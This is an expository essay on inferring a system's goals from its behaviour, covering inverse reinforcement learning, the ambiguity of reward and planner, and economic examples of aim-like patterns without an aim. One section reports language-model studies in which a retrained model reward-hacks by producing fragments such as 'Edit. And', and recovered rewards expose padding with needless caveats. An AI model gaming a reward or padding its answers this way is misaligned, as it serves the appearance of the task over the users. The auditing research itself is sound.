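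The final weights are those that make the record most probable. As in the goal-directedness score, "maximum entropy" means that the exponential formula gives the most random set of choices that still matches the observed features. Many later methods apply the formula to single actions. They assume that a system picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected afterwards.

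Ziebart and colleagues used records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They fitted their model's weights to a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403. The model's most likely route covered 79 percent of the distance drivers traveled and matched at least nine-tenths of the route on 53 percent of trips. Predicting the fastest route instead gave 72 percent and 43 percent. The researchers gave the model each trip's start and end points, so it recovered how drivers weighed roads and turns but not where they wanted to go.

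### One record, two targets

Suppose an auditor is considering two targets for a lender, repayment and the group composition of its borrowers. She gives refusals a reward of 0 and scores approvals like this:

| Applicant | Repayment | Group composition |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, good score | +1 | +1 |
| Group A, poor score | −1 | +1 |
| Group B, good score | +1 | −1 |
| Group B, poor score | −1 | −1 |

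Her record contains 50 applicants from A, all with good scores, and 50 from B, all with poor scores. The lender approved 44 from A and 6 from B.

She fits the repayment reward first. If its weight is θ, the chance of approval is e^θ/(e^θ + 1) for a good score and 1/(e^θ + 1) for a poor one. The lender's actual approvals earn a total reward of 44 − 6 = 38. At θ = 0, each approval is a coin flip and the predicted total is 0, so θ must be higher. The predicted total is about 23 at θ = 1 and about 38 at θ = 2, which matches the record.

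When she tries group composition, she gets the same numbers at every step, because both rewards assign +1 to every applicant from A in the record and −1 to every applicant from B. The likelihood ratio between the two targets is therefore 1. Mixtures of the two fit equally well if their weights add up to 2. The lender might put 1 on each target, or 5 on repayment and −3 on group composition. In the second case it favors group B, but not by enough to approve many people with poor scores. With a million more applicants of the same two kinds, she could estimate the sum more precisely, but she still couldn't learn how it is divided between the targets.

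A few applicants from B with good scores would help much more. At a weight of 2, a lender that wants repayment approves such an applicant 88 percent of the time, while a lender that wants fewer borrowers from B approves one 12 percent of the time. One such approval favors repayment by a factor of about 7, and two favor it by a factor of about 54. The auditor needs cases in which her candidate targets predict different decisions. Challengers to an electoral map have the same need when race and party coincide.

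The auditor also has to include everything that affects the lender's decision when she describes each situation. The steering lender's next decision depends on how many people from group B it has already approved. If she leaves out that count, no weights on applicants' scores and groups can reproduce the lender's decisions. The procedure will still return its best-fitting weights, which will show a small, constant penalty for belonging to group B.

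### Rewards that produce the same behavior

Some ambiguity would remain even if the auditor knew the whole policy. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it passes Ng and Russell's test for any system. The exponential formula rules out a constant reward for most records, because it predicts that a lender with such a reward would choose each option with equal probability.

The units of the reward are also ambiguous. Amin and Singh give an example in which four situations have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an optimal agent acts the same way under both sets. If the agent follows the exponential formula, the auditor can't tell strong preferences from careful choices, as in the example of the mouse and its cheese.

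Potential shaping is harder to spot. Pick any number Φ(*s*) for each situation *s*, and change the reward to

*r*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

The additions cancel along any path, except for −Φ for the starting situation, which is the same whatever the system does. Each step adds γΦ for the situation the system moves into, and the next step, discounted by γ, subtracts the same amount.

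Take the earlier choice between a fee of 200 and a loan with three yearly payments of 100, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 190 after the first payment, 100 after the second, and 0 at the start and the end.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make the loan, collect first payment | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 190 − 0 = 271 |
| Collect second payment | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 100 − 190 = 0 |
| Collect third payment | 100 | 100 + 0 − 100 = 0 |
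| Take the fee instead | 200 | 200 + 0 − 0 = 200 |

The loan is worth 271 and the fee 200 under both rewards, so the lender makes the same choice. But the original reward seems to describe a lender that wants to be repaid, while the shaped reward seems to describe one that wants to sign loans and doesn't care what happens afterward.

Suppose a recession begins and every borrower defaults after the first payment. If the shaped reward may depend on where an action leads, as in the formula, a loan that leads straight to default earns only 100 + 0 − 0 = 100, the same as under the original reward. The two rewards therefore agree in the recession too, and the difference between them is harmless. But many methods base rewards only on the situation and the action. An auditor using such a method could record a flat 271 for making a loan, which fits the years before the recession perfectly. She would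 then predict that the lender will keep lending, but a lender that valued the payments would switch to the fee.

### What one set of conditions leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out the complete set of rewards that fit a given policy, assuming the exponential formula and rewards that depend on the situation and action. They are

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γE[*v*(*s*′)].

Here π is the policy, λ measures how randomly the system chooses, E is the average over the situations *s*′ that might follow, and *v* is any function of the situation. For any *v* the auditor chooses, the formula gives one reward, which produces exactly the observed policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar on models of people's choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous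 situations and actions, and adds that rewards are also unconstrained in situations the system never reaches.

The gap exists because there are more unknown rewards than independent numbers in the policy. If a lender sorts applicants into 1,000 types and can approve or refuse each, there are 2,000 unknown rewards. Its policy supplies only 1,000 independent numbers, the approval rate for each type, so 1,000 remain free. An action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for the situations it leads to, and the policy reflects only the two combined.

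One reward in the set, obtained by setting *v* to 0 everywhere, is the logarithm of the policy. It gives the system the most reward for doing whatever it usually does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-policy reward as a convenient representative of the set. The log-policy reward explains behavior no better than saying that Dennett's lectern stays where it is because it wants to. It also exists for any policy that gives every action some chance, including that of a cutoff lender that makes occasional errors. IRL will therefore return a reward whether or not the system has a target, so an auditor can't use a successful fit to tell a target from a fixed rule.

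The gap matters less when decisions don't affect what comes next. If approving an applicant doesn't change who applies afterwards, the terms in *v* are the same for approval and refusal, so they cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving λ ln[π(approve)/π(refuse)]. The auditor can then set the reward for every refusal to 0 and calculate the value of approving each type of applicant. She still learns nothing about types that never applied, which is why the record with only two kinds of applicant couldn't separate repayment from group composition.

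### Two sets of conditions

For decisions with lasting effects, Cao and colleagues proved that an auditor can identify the reward function, up to a constant added to every reward, by using behavior from two sets of conditions. This works if the auditor knows the policies of two agents with the same reward function, and the agents' discount factors or the consequences of their actions differ enough.

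In the loan example, a lender that values the payments and one that gets a flat 271 for making a loan are indistinguishable at γ = 0.9. When γ drops to 0.5, so that the future counts for less, the first lender takes the fee instead, while the second still makes the loan.

An auditor would need to check the theorem's conditions. The two agents must share a reward function, and she must know both discount factors and how randomly the agents choose. "Different enough" means that the system's actions affect later situations in sufficiently varied ways. If the cases are nearly alike, the equations still have a unique solution in theory, but small errors in the estimated approval rates can produce large errors in the reward. If no reward fits both policies, she learns that the agents have different targets or don't choose in the way she assumed.

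If a frozen rule makes the same choices under both sets of conditions, the theorem implies that the only reward that fits both is the log-policy reward, up to a constant. An auditor who recovers this reward has learned that the lender's choices don't respond to their later consequences. She would expect this from a fixed rule, but a lender that valued each approval for its own sake would look the same.

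Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from how the reward is written, such as in dollars or cents, and new conditions can't remove it. They also include the constant reward in this category, because an indifferent agent may behave in any way, so no experiment can rule that reward out. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards both fit the behavior seen so far but would lead to different behavior under other conditions, so observing the agent under those conditions can remove it. Repayment and group composition are ambiguous in this sense.

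If an agent is strictly optimal and its rewards depend only on the situation, an observer who can design the agent's surroundings at will can provably remove all the experimental ambiguity. The number of environments she needs grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. Most auditors can't choose their own experiments and have to wait for conditions to change by themselves. How much they lose as a result is a separate dispute.

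### When the assumed chooser is wrong

All these results require a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how a system's choices follow from its reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether a small error in this model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. It derives exact conditions for how far a system's behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. The effect depends on the kind of error, and the lending example shows two very different cases.

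Getting the level of rationality wrong is often harmless. The approval rate of 88 percent gave a weight of 2. If the lender is twice as consistent as the auditor assumed, the true weight is 1 and every other weight halves too, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. The error causes problems when the lender is more consistent in some decisions than in others. If the lender checks large loans carefully and decides small ones almost at random, its approval rate for small loans will be close to 50 percent for everyone. An auditor who assumes equal care for all loans will conclude that the lender doesn't care whether small ones are repaid.

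A small error in the assumed discount factor can do more damage. Suppose applicants from group A want loans that return 200 after one year, and applicants from group B want loans that return 516 after ten. The lender cares only about money, and its discount factor is 0.9. Both loans are worth about 180 to it, so it approves them equally often. An auditor who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 values A's loans at 190 and B's at 309, so she expects the lender to prefer B's loans. When she sees that it doesn't, and her reward model includes a term for group membership, she infers a penalty of 119 against B. If she assumes 0.85, she values the loans at 170 and 102 and infers a bonus of 68 for B. An error of 0.05 in either direction leads her to infer a preference between groups that the lender doesn't have, and the direction determines which group it appears to favor.

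Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with inferring what people want, and people fit the standard models badly. Human discounting, for instance, is closer to hyperbolic than exponential, steep over short delays and shallower over long ones. They cite 2021 experiments in which Chan and colleagues found that a wrong behavioral model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. An automated lender may fit better than a person, because its makers may have programmed it to discount at a constant rate, but an outside auditor still has to guess the rate. The auditor's task is harder if she doesn't know how rational the system is, a problem central to the argument that behavior never uniquely determines a goal.

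### Reconstructing what language models learned to seek

Since 2024, researchers have tried IRL on language models, where they can check the answer. Developers often tune a model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, and then adjust the language model to produce responses that score well without straying too far from its earlier version. In theory, the result has the same exponential form that Ziebart and colleagues assumed for routes:

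π_tuned(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_before(*y* | *x*) e^(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β),

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response, *R* is the reward and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier version. If tuning made one response 20 times as likely relative to another, the first must have had the higher reward. Comparing responses to the same prompt also cancels any part of the reward that depends on the prompt alone, which is the part that Cao and colleagues proved one set of conditions leaves open.

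In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used a toxicity classifier as the reward to tune two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then fitted a new reward that scored the tuned models' non-toxic text above toxic text from the earlier versions. This fitted reward distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. The researchers had sorted the examples by toxicity, so the data already strongly indicated what the reward should measure.

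They also tested the recovered rewards by using them to retune the original models. For the smaller model, the chance of toxic output on one set of prompts fell from 12.4 percent to 6.2 percent with the recovered reward and to 6.7 percent with the true reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7 percent to 22.3 percent with the recovered reward and to 22.2 percent with the true reward. The match for the larger model is weaker evidence than it looks, because there was little change to reproduce.

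The same study shows the ambiguity. The researchers fitted the smaller model's reward for 60 rounds, producing 60 versions, and plotted eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some heavily penalized toxic text, some heavily rewarded harmless text, and others did neither as strongly. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a problem for an auditor who wants to know which one the model has.

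In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) track the range of plausible rewards instead of choosing one. They start with a broad distribution over the reward weights and narrow it as they add pairs of responses, one from a tuned model and one from its earlier version. Their main tests used a detoxified version of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with a billion parameters. Using five successive rounds of data instead of one lowered the log-determinant, a measure of the distribution's volume, from −196 to −897. Accuracy was 76 percent with one round and 75 percent with five, so accuracy alone would not have shown how many rewards remained plausible.

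The large drop in volume is spread over many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal representation of text, the typical weight's standard deviation fell by only about 16 percent. The calculation also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A narrow distribution therefore means that few rewards of that form remain plausible, but it isn't evidence for or against rewards of other forms.

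Retraining showed a difference between the rewards that was not visible in their accuracy. When Bou and colleagues tuned the original model with the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and cut toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

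An auditor could also use disagreement among the plausible rewards to find cases where she shouldn't trust her inferred reward. The researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested how well various measures identified the responses to those prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, disagreement among the plausible rewards scored 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity of the output scored at most 0.58.

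Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on the pairs that a recovered reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They report that this recovers detoxified models' rewards better than treating all pairs alike. This is probably because easy pairs fit nearly every candidate reward, while harder pairs rule some out, as applicants from B with good scores did for the lender's auditor.

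Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and five known reward models. They trained a network to pick out the tuned model's response when it was mixed with four from its earlier version, and used the network's score as the reconstructed reward. The reconstructed reward's ranking of responses correlated with the true reward's ranking at 0.81 to 0.89, depending on the reward model. The two rewards ranked pairs of responses in the same order 84 to 88 percent of the time.

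They then tuned the earlier version with the reconstructed reward and had GPT-4 compare the new model's responses with those of the original tuned model. The new model won 48 percent of the comparisons on average, where 50 percent would mean the two were equally good. But a method that learns directly from pairs of responses, without building a separate reward, won 49.6 percent in a similar test. This illustrates Abbeel and Ng's point that a model can reproduce behavior almost perfectly without anyone recovering the reward behind it. Retraining therefore shows only that a reward is good enough for the conditions tested, and other rewards may be too. Beigi and colleagues accept this and claim only to have found a reward that explains how tuning changed the model.

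Such a reward can still help an auditor. When Beigi and colleagues broke theirs into parts, they found 22 features associated with padding answers, including needless restatements and caveats. This required responses already known to exploit the reward, and they estimate that 100 to 500 examples are enough. The method is therefore better at explaining a known fault than at discovering an unsuspected one.

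Agreement on familiar prompts also doesn't rule out the kind of failure seen in the recession, which exposed a difference between two rewards. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that two rewards can produce identical outputs in training but encourage very different behavior when the inputs change. It suggests reporting a distribution over plausible rewards, as Bou and colleagues do.

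These experiments used models far smaller than today's leading systems. The researchers knew that tuning had optimized a reward because they had done the tuning themselves or set it up, and they could also sample the model from before tuning. An outside auditor who has only a deployed model's log can't compare the model with an earlier version, so she can't tell which habits came from the reward and which the model already had.

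## The case that behavior never fixes the goal

Suppose one lender's programmers instructed it to stop at 420 approvals for group B. Another lender learned from the past decisions of a prejudiced loan officer, and now treats every applicant as the programmed lender would in every possible situation. The two lenders have the same policy, so each is equally likely to produce any given record. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 for a day's log, for ten years of logs, and for any experiment limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. An auditor can't tell from such evidence which lender's target was designed and which was emergent.

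A record can still be evidence against some origins. If someone had sorted applicants into 1,000 types and tossed a coin to approve or refuse each type, the chance of getting the cutoff lender's policy would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the auditor can safely dismiss that explanation. Training is harder to distinguish from deliberate programming, because a model trained on decisions that followed a cutoff could easily learn the same cutoff.

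### Rewards and planners

Skeptics also argue that behavior can't show what a system's target is, wherever it came from. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that behavior depends on a reward function and a planner, neither of which an observer can see. The planner is whatever process turns the reward into a policy, and it may be perfectly rational, shortsighted or biased.

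*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would say the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes the student overvalues the short term might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

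Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming a planner, usually a near-optimal one. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption but suppose that the observer knows the complete policy π and how the environment responds to every action, so she would learn nothing from further observation. A planner *p* and a reward *R* are compatible with the policy if *p*(*R*) = π.

Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. The behavior therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. The theorem also shows that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward. An observer who has chosen such a planner can always find a reward to go with it, but she can't tell from the behavior which planner to choose.

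When the planner is known, watching the system under new conditions can remove much of the ambiguity. With an unknown planner it may not, because the planner might work differently under each set of conditions. The same problem arises with likelihoods. The probability of a policy given a reward is

*P*(π | *R*) = Σ *P*(π | *R*, *p*) *P*(*p*),

where the sum covers all possible planners. The auditor can't calculate how well a target predicts the record until she has decided how probable each planner is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be the case without some further assumption.

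### Three explanations that always fit

Suppose the steering lender has approved 420 people from group B and then refuses another well-qualified applicant from B. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that would fit this refusal and every other decision.

| Explanation | Reward for approving | Reward for refusing | How the lender chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Carries out its policy, whatever the reward |
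| It wants exactly what it does | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| It wants the opposite and always fails | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

For approved applicants, the rewards in the two columns are swapped. The same method works for the cutoff lender, the repayment lender, or a broken lender that refuses everyone. The lender whose goal is to do exactly what it does resembles Dennett's lectern.

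The lender's behavior also has two opposite explanations. The lender may want to hold down B's approvals and be good at it, which is what a sensible observer would probably say. Or it may want as many of those approvals as possible and reliably choose the worst way to get them.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't remove them

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They argue that preferring the simplest explanation of behavior doesn't favor the sensible one.

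Applying a compatible planner to its reward gives the policy and takes only a short extra piece of code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a short extra piece of code can also build each of the degenerate pairs from the policy. Suppose the shortest program for the lender's policy is 10,000 bits long, getting the policy from a pair takes 20 more bits, and building a degenerate pair from the policy takes 30. Then every compatible pair needs at least 9,980 bits, and the degenerate ones need at most 10,030.

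The sensible pair of planner and reward has to separate the system's goal from its mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this takes a lot of additional information. If describing that pair takes 12,000 bits, a method that favors simplicity will reject it for a simpler pair that fits the same behavior.

A reward and its negative are about equally complex for a different reason. Any pair of planner and reward can be reversed by flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones. The two changes cancel, so the behavior stays the same, and they add only a few symbols to the program. Repeating them restores the original, so neither version can be much longer than the other. Programmers write both code that maximizes and code that minimizes. Machine-learning programs usually minimize a quantity called the loss, and someone who mistook the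 loss for the reward would conclude that the program's goal was to make errors and that it kept failing.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. The lender that wants nothing has a planner that doesn't need to run the policy repeatedly. The lender that wants exactly what it does seems to need a planner that runs the policy once for each available action to find the one with a reward of 1, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner able to read the reward's code can avoid this repetition. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three explanations, but not a mixture, such as a lender that wants nothing on odd-numbered days and exactly what it does on even-numbered ones.

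### The cost of acting on a wrong guess

Acting on a wrongly inferred reward may do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, how much less reward a policy earns than the best possible policy would. They borrow a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. Without any assumption about the distortion, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst available policy.

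The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Suppose a bank wants a new lender that will serve the old one's goal more effectively, and it has ten applicants. One candidate reward gives 1 for each approval and 0 for each refusal, and its opposite swaps these values. If the new lender approves seven people, it earns 7 under the first reward and 3 under the second. The best possible total is 10 under either reward, so its regrets are 3 and 7. The two regrets add up to 10 however many people it approves, so at least one of them must be 5 or more, which is half of the worst possible regret.

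Everitt and colleagues say the result isn't surprising, because a reward signal that can be distorted arbitrarily has no connection to the true reward. The bound also concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the opposite reward is at all likely.

### How strong is the simplicity result?

The theorem about planners is certain, but the claims about simplicity are weaker. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some languages the sensible pair could be the single character "0" and every other pair extremely long. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore call their simplicity results "semi-formal" and limit them to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps for building the degenerate pairs are short. How to define a reasonable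 language is an open problem.

A reviewer for the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference objected to a draft on similar grounds. The draft put no upper limit on its constants, and the number of pairs that counted among the simplest grew exponentially with those constants. The reviewer expected the central claim to hold but wanted more rigorous support for it, and raised the paper's score after reading the response.

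Small differences in length can also matter a lot. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit, so a pair 30 bits longer than another is about a billion times less probable, even if both count as "among the simplest". If the sensible pair were the shortest way to produce the policy, a preference for simplicity would strongly favor it over the degenerate pairs built from that policy.

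Armstrong and Mindermann base their doubts about this on human psychology. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of human preferences would have to specify how strong that bias is for wine and for chocolate. Judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. Philosophers have looked for a simple theory of rationality for thousands of years without success. These are good reasons to think the sensible explanation of a person is complicated, but they don't show that some other explanation of the same behavior is shorter.

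They also apply less well to machines. The repayment lender's policy would be enormous if written out as a table, but a short training program and a file of old loans might reproduce it. The shortest description of that lender could well include repayment as its target. A preference for simplicity might then rule out the three degenerate explanations, but it would still do little to rule out the opposite of the sensible explanation, because the two differ by only a few symbols.

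### Does the auditor need the true goal?

All the compatible pairs produce the same policy, so they make the same predictions about an unmodified system. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender will refuse qualified applicants from B next month doesn't have to choose among them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a similar point about the beliefs and goals that people attribute to AI systems. Many attributions may predict the same behavior in the situations that matter, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

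Real auditors have a log rather than the complete policy, so they must also guess what the system would do in cases the log doesn't cover. Simplicity helps with that guess. According to *Learning human preferences*, it is very effective for choosing among mechanisms that could produce the same behavior, but not for deciding which parts of a mechanism are its preferences.

The true goal matters more when someone changes the system. Suppose engineers add a bonus for approving applicants from B to the steering lender's reward. If the lender's goal was fewer approvals from B and it planned well, a large enough bonus would make it approve more of them. If its goal was more approvals but it always chose the option with the lowest reward, the bonus would make it approve even fewer. A lender that merely carried out its policy wouldn't change its decisions. All three could have produced the same log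 before the change.

The goal also matters for blame. A court that asks whether a lender refused people "because of" their group needs more than an accurate forecast of the lender's next thousand decisions.

### Assuming that the system is competent

People often agree about what other people want, even though the theorem applies to their judgments too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as rational and which goals are likely.

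Shah and colleagues examine how much an observer has to assume to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. They first assume that the agent plans the same way in similar tasks. This rules out planners that change arbitrarily from task to task, but an agent that always maximizes a reward still looks the same as one that always minimizes its negative. To tell these two apart, the researchers also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that the observer already knows its reward in some of the tasks.

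They tried both approaches on simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as overconfidence and shortsightedness. They trained a neural network to imitate each agent's planning, then worked backward from the network to the reward. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

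Competence is easy for an auditor to assume, but the assumption can lead the auditor to mistake a fault for a motive. Suppose the 180 qualified applicants from B were refused because the database at the branch that serves them fills up after 420 approvals. An auditor who assumes that the lender does what it wants will report this bug as a target. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same complaint about economists who infer people's preferences from their choices, since someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

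Using known rewards avoids this mistake but requires information from outside the record. The auditor might know from a contract that the lender's only goal in making car loans is repayment, and use those loans to learn how well the lender pursues a goal. She would then have to assume that the lender handles mortgages with the same skill.

### Allowing only goals about consequences

Another reply is to exclude goals that refer to the system's own actions, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their goal-directedness score. They mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative. Either approach counts against the hypothesis that the lender's goal is to take exactly the actions it takes, because the reward for that goal refers to the lender's own actions and is about as complicated as its policy.

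A lender that wants repayment gets the same score as one that wants nothing but has the same policy, because the score depends only on the policy and its surroundings. Someone who shares Dennett's view would see no further difference between the two lenders. The opposite goal also gets the same score unless results worse than chance count as negative, and counting them that way assumes that systems succeed at what they want.

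An auditor who uses this reply has to decide what counts as a consequence. Each approval leaves an entry in the lender's database, so "make the database look like this" is formally a goal about an outcome, but allowing it brings back the goal she was trying to exclude. A strict rule against goals about actions may also exclude the target she is looking for, because a lender that refused people from B purely for the sake of refusing them would have a goal about its own actions. Computing the score also still requires more information than a log provides.

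### Knowing how the system was built

Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that looking inside a system can reveal what its behavior doesn't. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

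If Alice were a program, we could identify her goal by reading her code. One version of the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below half. But this works only if the variable labeled "chance of winning" represents that chance.

*Learning human preferences* considers a mechanism whose parts are not labeled as "beliefs" or "preferences." The labels can be assigned in several ways, and the simplest may treat almost everything as machinery for choosing actions, leaving almost nothing as preferences. Choosing a better labeling takes further assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Rajcic and Søgaard find a related weakness in tools for detecting goals inside neural networks. These tools learn from examples that researchers have already classified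 as goal-directed.

Knowing a system's history narrows the possibilities too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that observers can usually guess an animal's motives, because most animals spend their lives feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. Nobody has a comparable list of motives for language models. Their training rewards them for reducing prediction errors, but their goals, if they have any, may be as far from that as an animal's thoughts are from spreading its genes.

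An auditor who has only the record, without the code or training history, can still use what she knows about lenders in general. Most want to be repaid, and hardly any want defaults and fail to get them. She might reasonably start with odds of a million to one in favor of the repayment explanation over its opposite. Both explanations predict the same record, so reading it won't change those odds.

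## Whether aimed-looking patterns can arise without an aim

An auditor's starting odds also depend on how often aimed-looking patterns arise without an aim. If this is rare, a goal that fits the record well is probably real, but if it is common, a good fit proves little until she has compared the record with a neutral baseline. Economists have worked out examples since at least 1950 that show how easily such patterns can arise without an aim, but these examples don't measure how often that happens.

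### Shoppers who choose at random

People usually buy less of something when its price rises, and the standard explanation is that they weigh what they want against what it costs. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that random behavior would produce the same result. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes his consumers as equally likely to pick any combination of goods that uses up their budget.

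Suppose each of 1,000 shoppers has $60 to spend on coffee and tea, which both cost $2 a pack, and chooses at random how much coffee to buy. Each can buy from 0 to 30 packs of coffee, so the average is about 15. If the price of coffee rises to $3, each can buy at most 20 packs, and the average falls to about 10. No shopper decided to cut back. The average fell because the higher price reduced the most coffee each could buy.

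The price rise also makes the shoppers poorer, so economists ask what would happen if someone made up the loss. With $75, a shopper could still afford the old average of 15 packs of each. She could buy at most 25 packs of coffee, so average coffee purchases would be 12.5 packs, still less than before. Sundstrom (2014) notes that rational choice theory predicts the same for compensated shoppers. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, adds that the random shoppers' average choices pass a standard test for consistent preferences.

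A second crowd of 1,000 deliberate shoppers, who like coffee and tea equally and always split their money evenly, would each buy 15 packs of coffee before the price rise and 10 after it, or 12.5 if they were compensated. An auditor with only the store's totals could hardly tell the two crowds apart.

Individual receipts would help, especially pairs linked to the same person. Suppose a shopper bought 5 packs of coffee and 25 of tea at the old prices, then 21 of coffee and 6 of tea after the compensated rise in the price of coffee. Both times she could have afforded the other combination with money left over, but she chose the one with more coffee only when coffee was expensive. No fixed preference explains both choices. A deliberate shopper with stable tastes would never contradict herself like this. A random shopper has a one in five chance of doing so in each such pair of receipts, and about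 89 percent of random shoppers would do so at least once in ten pairs. *Becker random behavior* surveys six experiments that used Becker's random consumers as the alternative to rational choice, which makes them a neutral baseline for individual behavior.

*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts an objection from the economist Israel Kirzner, who said that Becker had not really eliminated rationality, because his consumers still accept the going prices. This matters to an auditor because somebody may have set those prices for a reason. A store that raised the price of coffee to make a small stock last longer would succeed even if its customers chose at random. The aim would be the store's, so an auditor would not find it by studying the shoppers.

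### Traders, neighbors and survivors

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that no program could buy above its value or sell below its cost. The markets still captured close to 100 percent of the possible gains from trade.

A small market shows how a rule against trading at a loss can capture most of the possible gains. Two buyers value an item at $10 and $6, and two sellers can supply it for $3 and $8. The largest possible total gain is $7, which requires the $10 buyer to trade with the $3 seller. Suppose pairs meet at random, repeatedly. Each buyer bids a random amount between zero and her value, each seller asks a random amount between his cost and $10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The best pair agrees in 35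 percent of its meetings, while the other two pairs that could profit agree in 10 or 11 percent of theirs. The best deal therefore happens first about 63 percent of the time. Otherwise, the two weaker deals happen, for a total gain of $5. On average, the traders capture 89 percent of the possible gains without trying to.

The market's rules matter too. In Gode and Sunder's design, traders keep getting new random quotes. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes that feature and finds that the no-loss rule is no longer enough to make the market efficient.

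The economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) shows how mild preferences can separate two groups almost completely. Suppose a neighborhood has 50 A families and 50 B families. The most demanding A family will stay as long as its group makes up at least 49 percent of the neighborhood, the next will stay at 48 percent, and so on down to a family that would stay at any share. At first everyone is content. Then the two most easygoing A families leave for jobs in another city and B families buy their houses, which lowers A's share to 48 percent. The most demanding A family now leaves, another B family moves in, and the share drops to 47 percent, so the next A family leaves. If B families keep buying the houses, this continues until no A families remain, even though the average A family would have stayed with its group at only a quarter of the residents.

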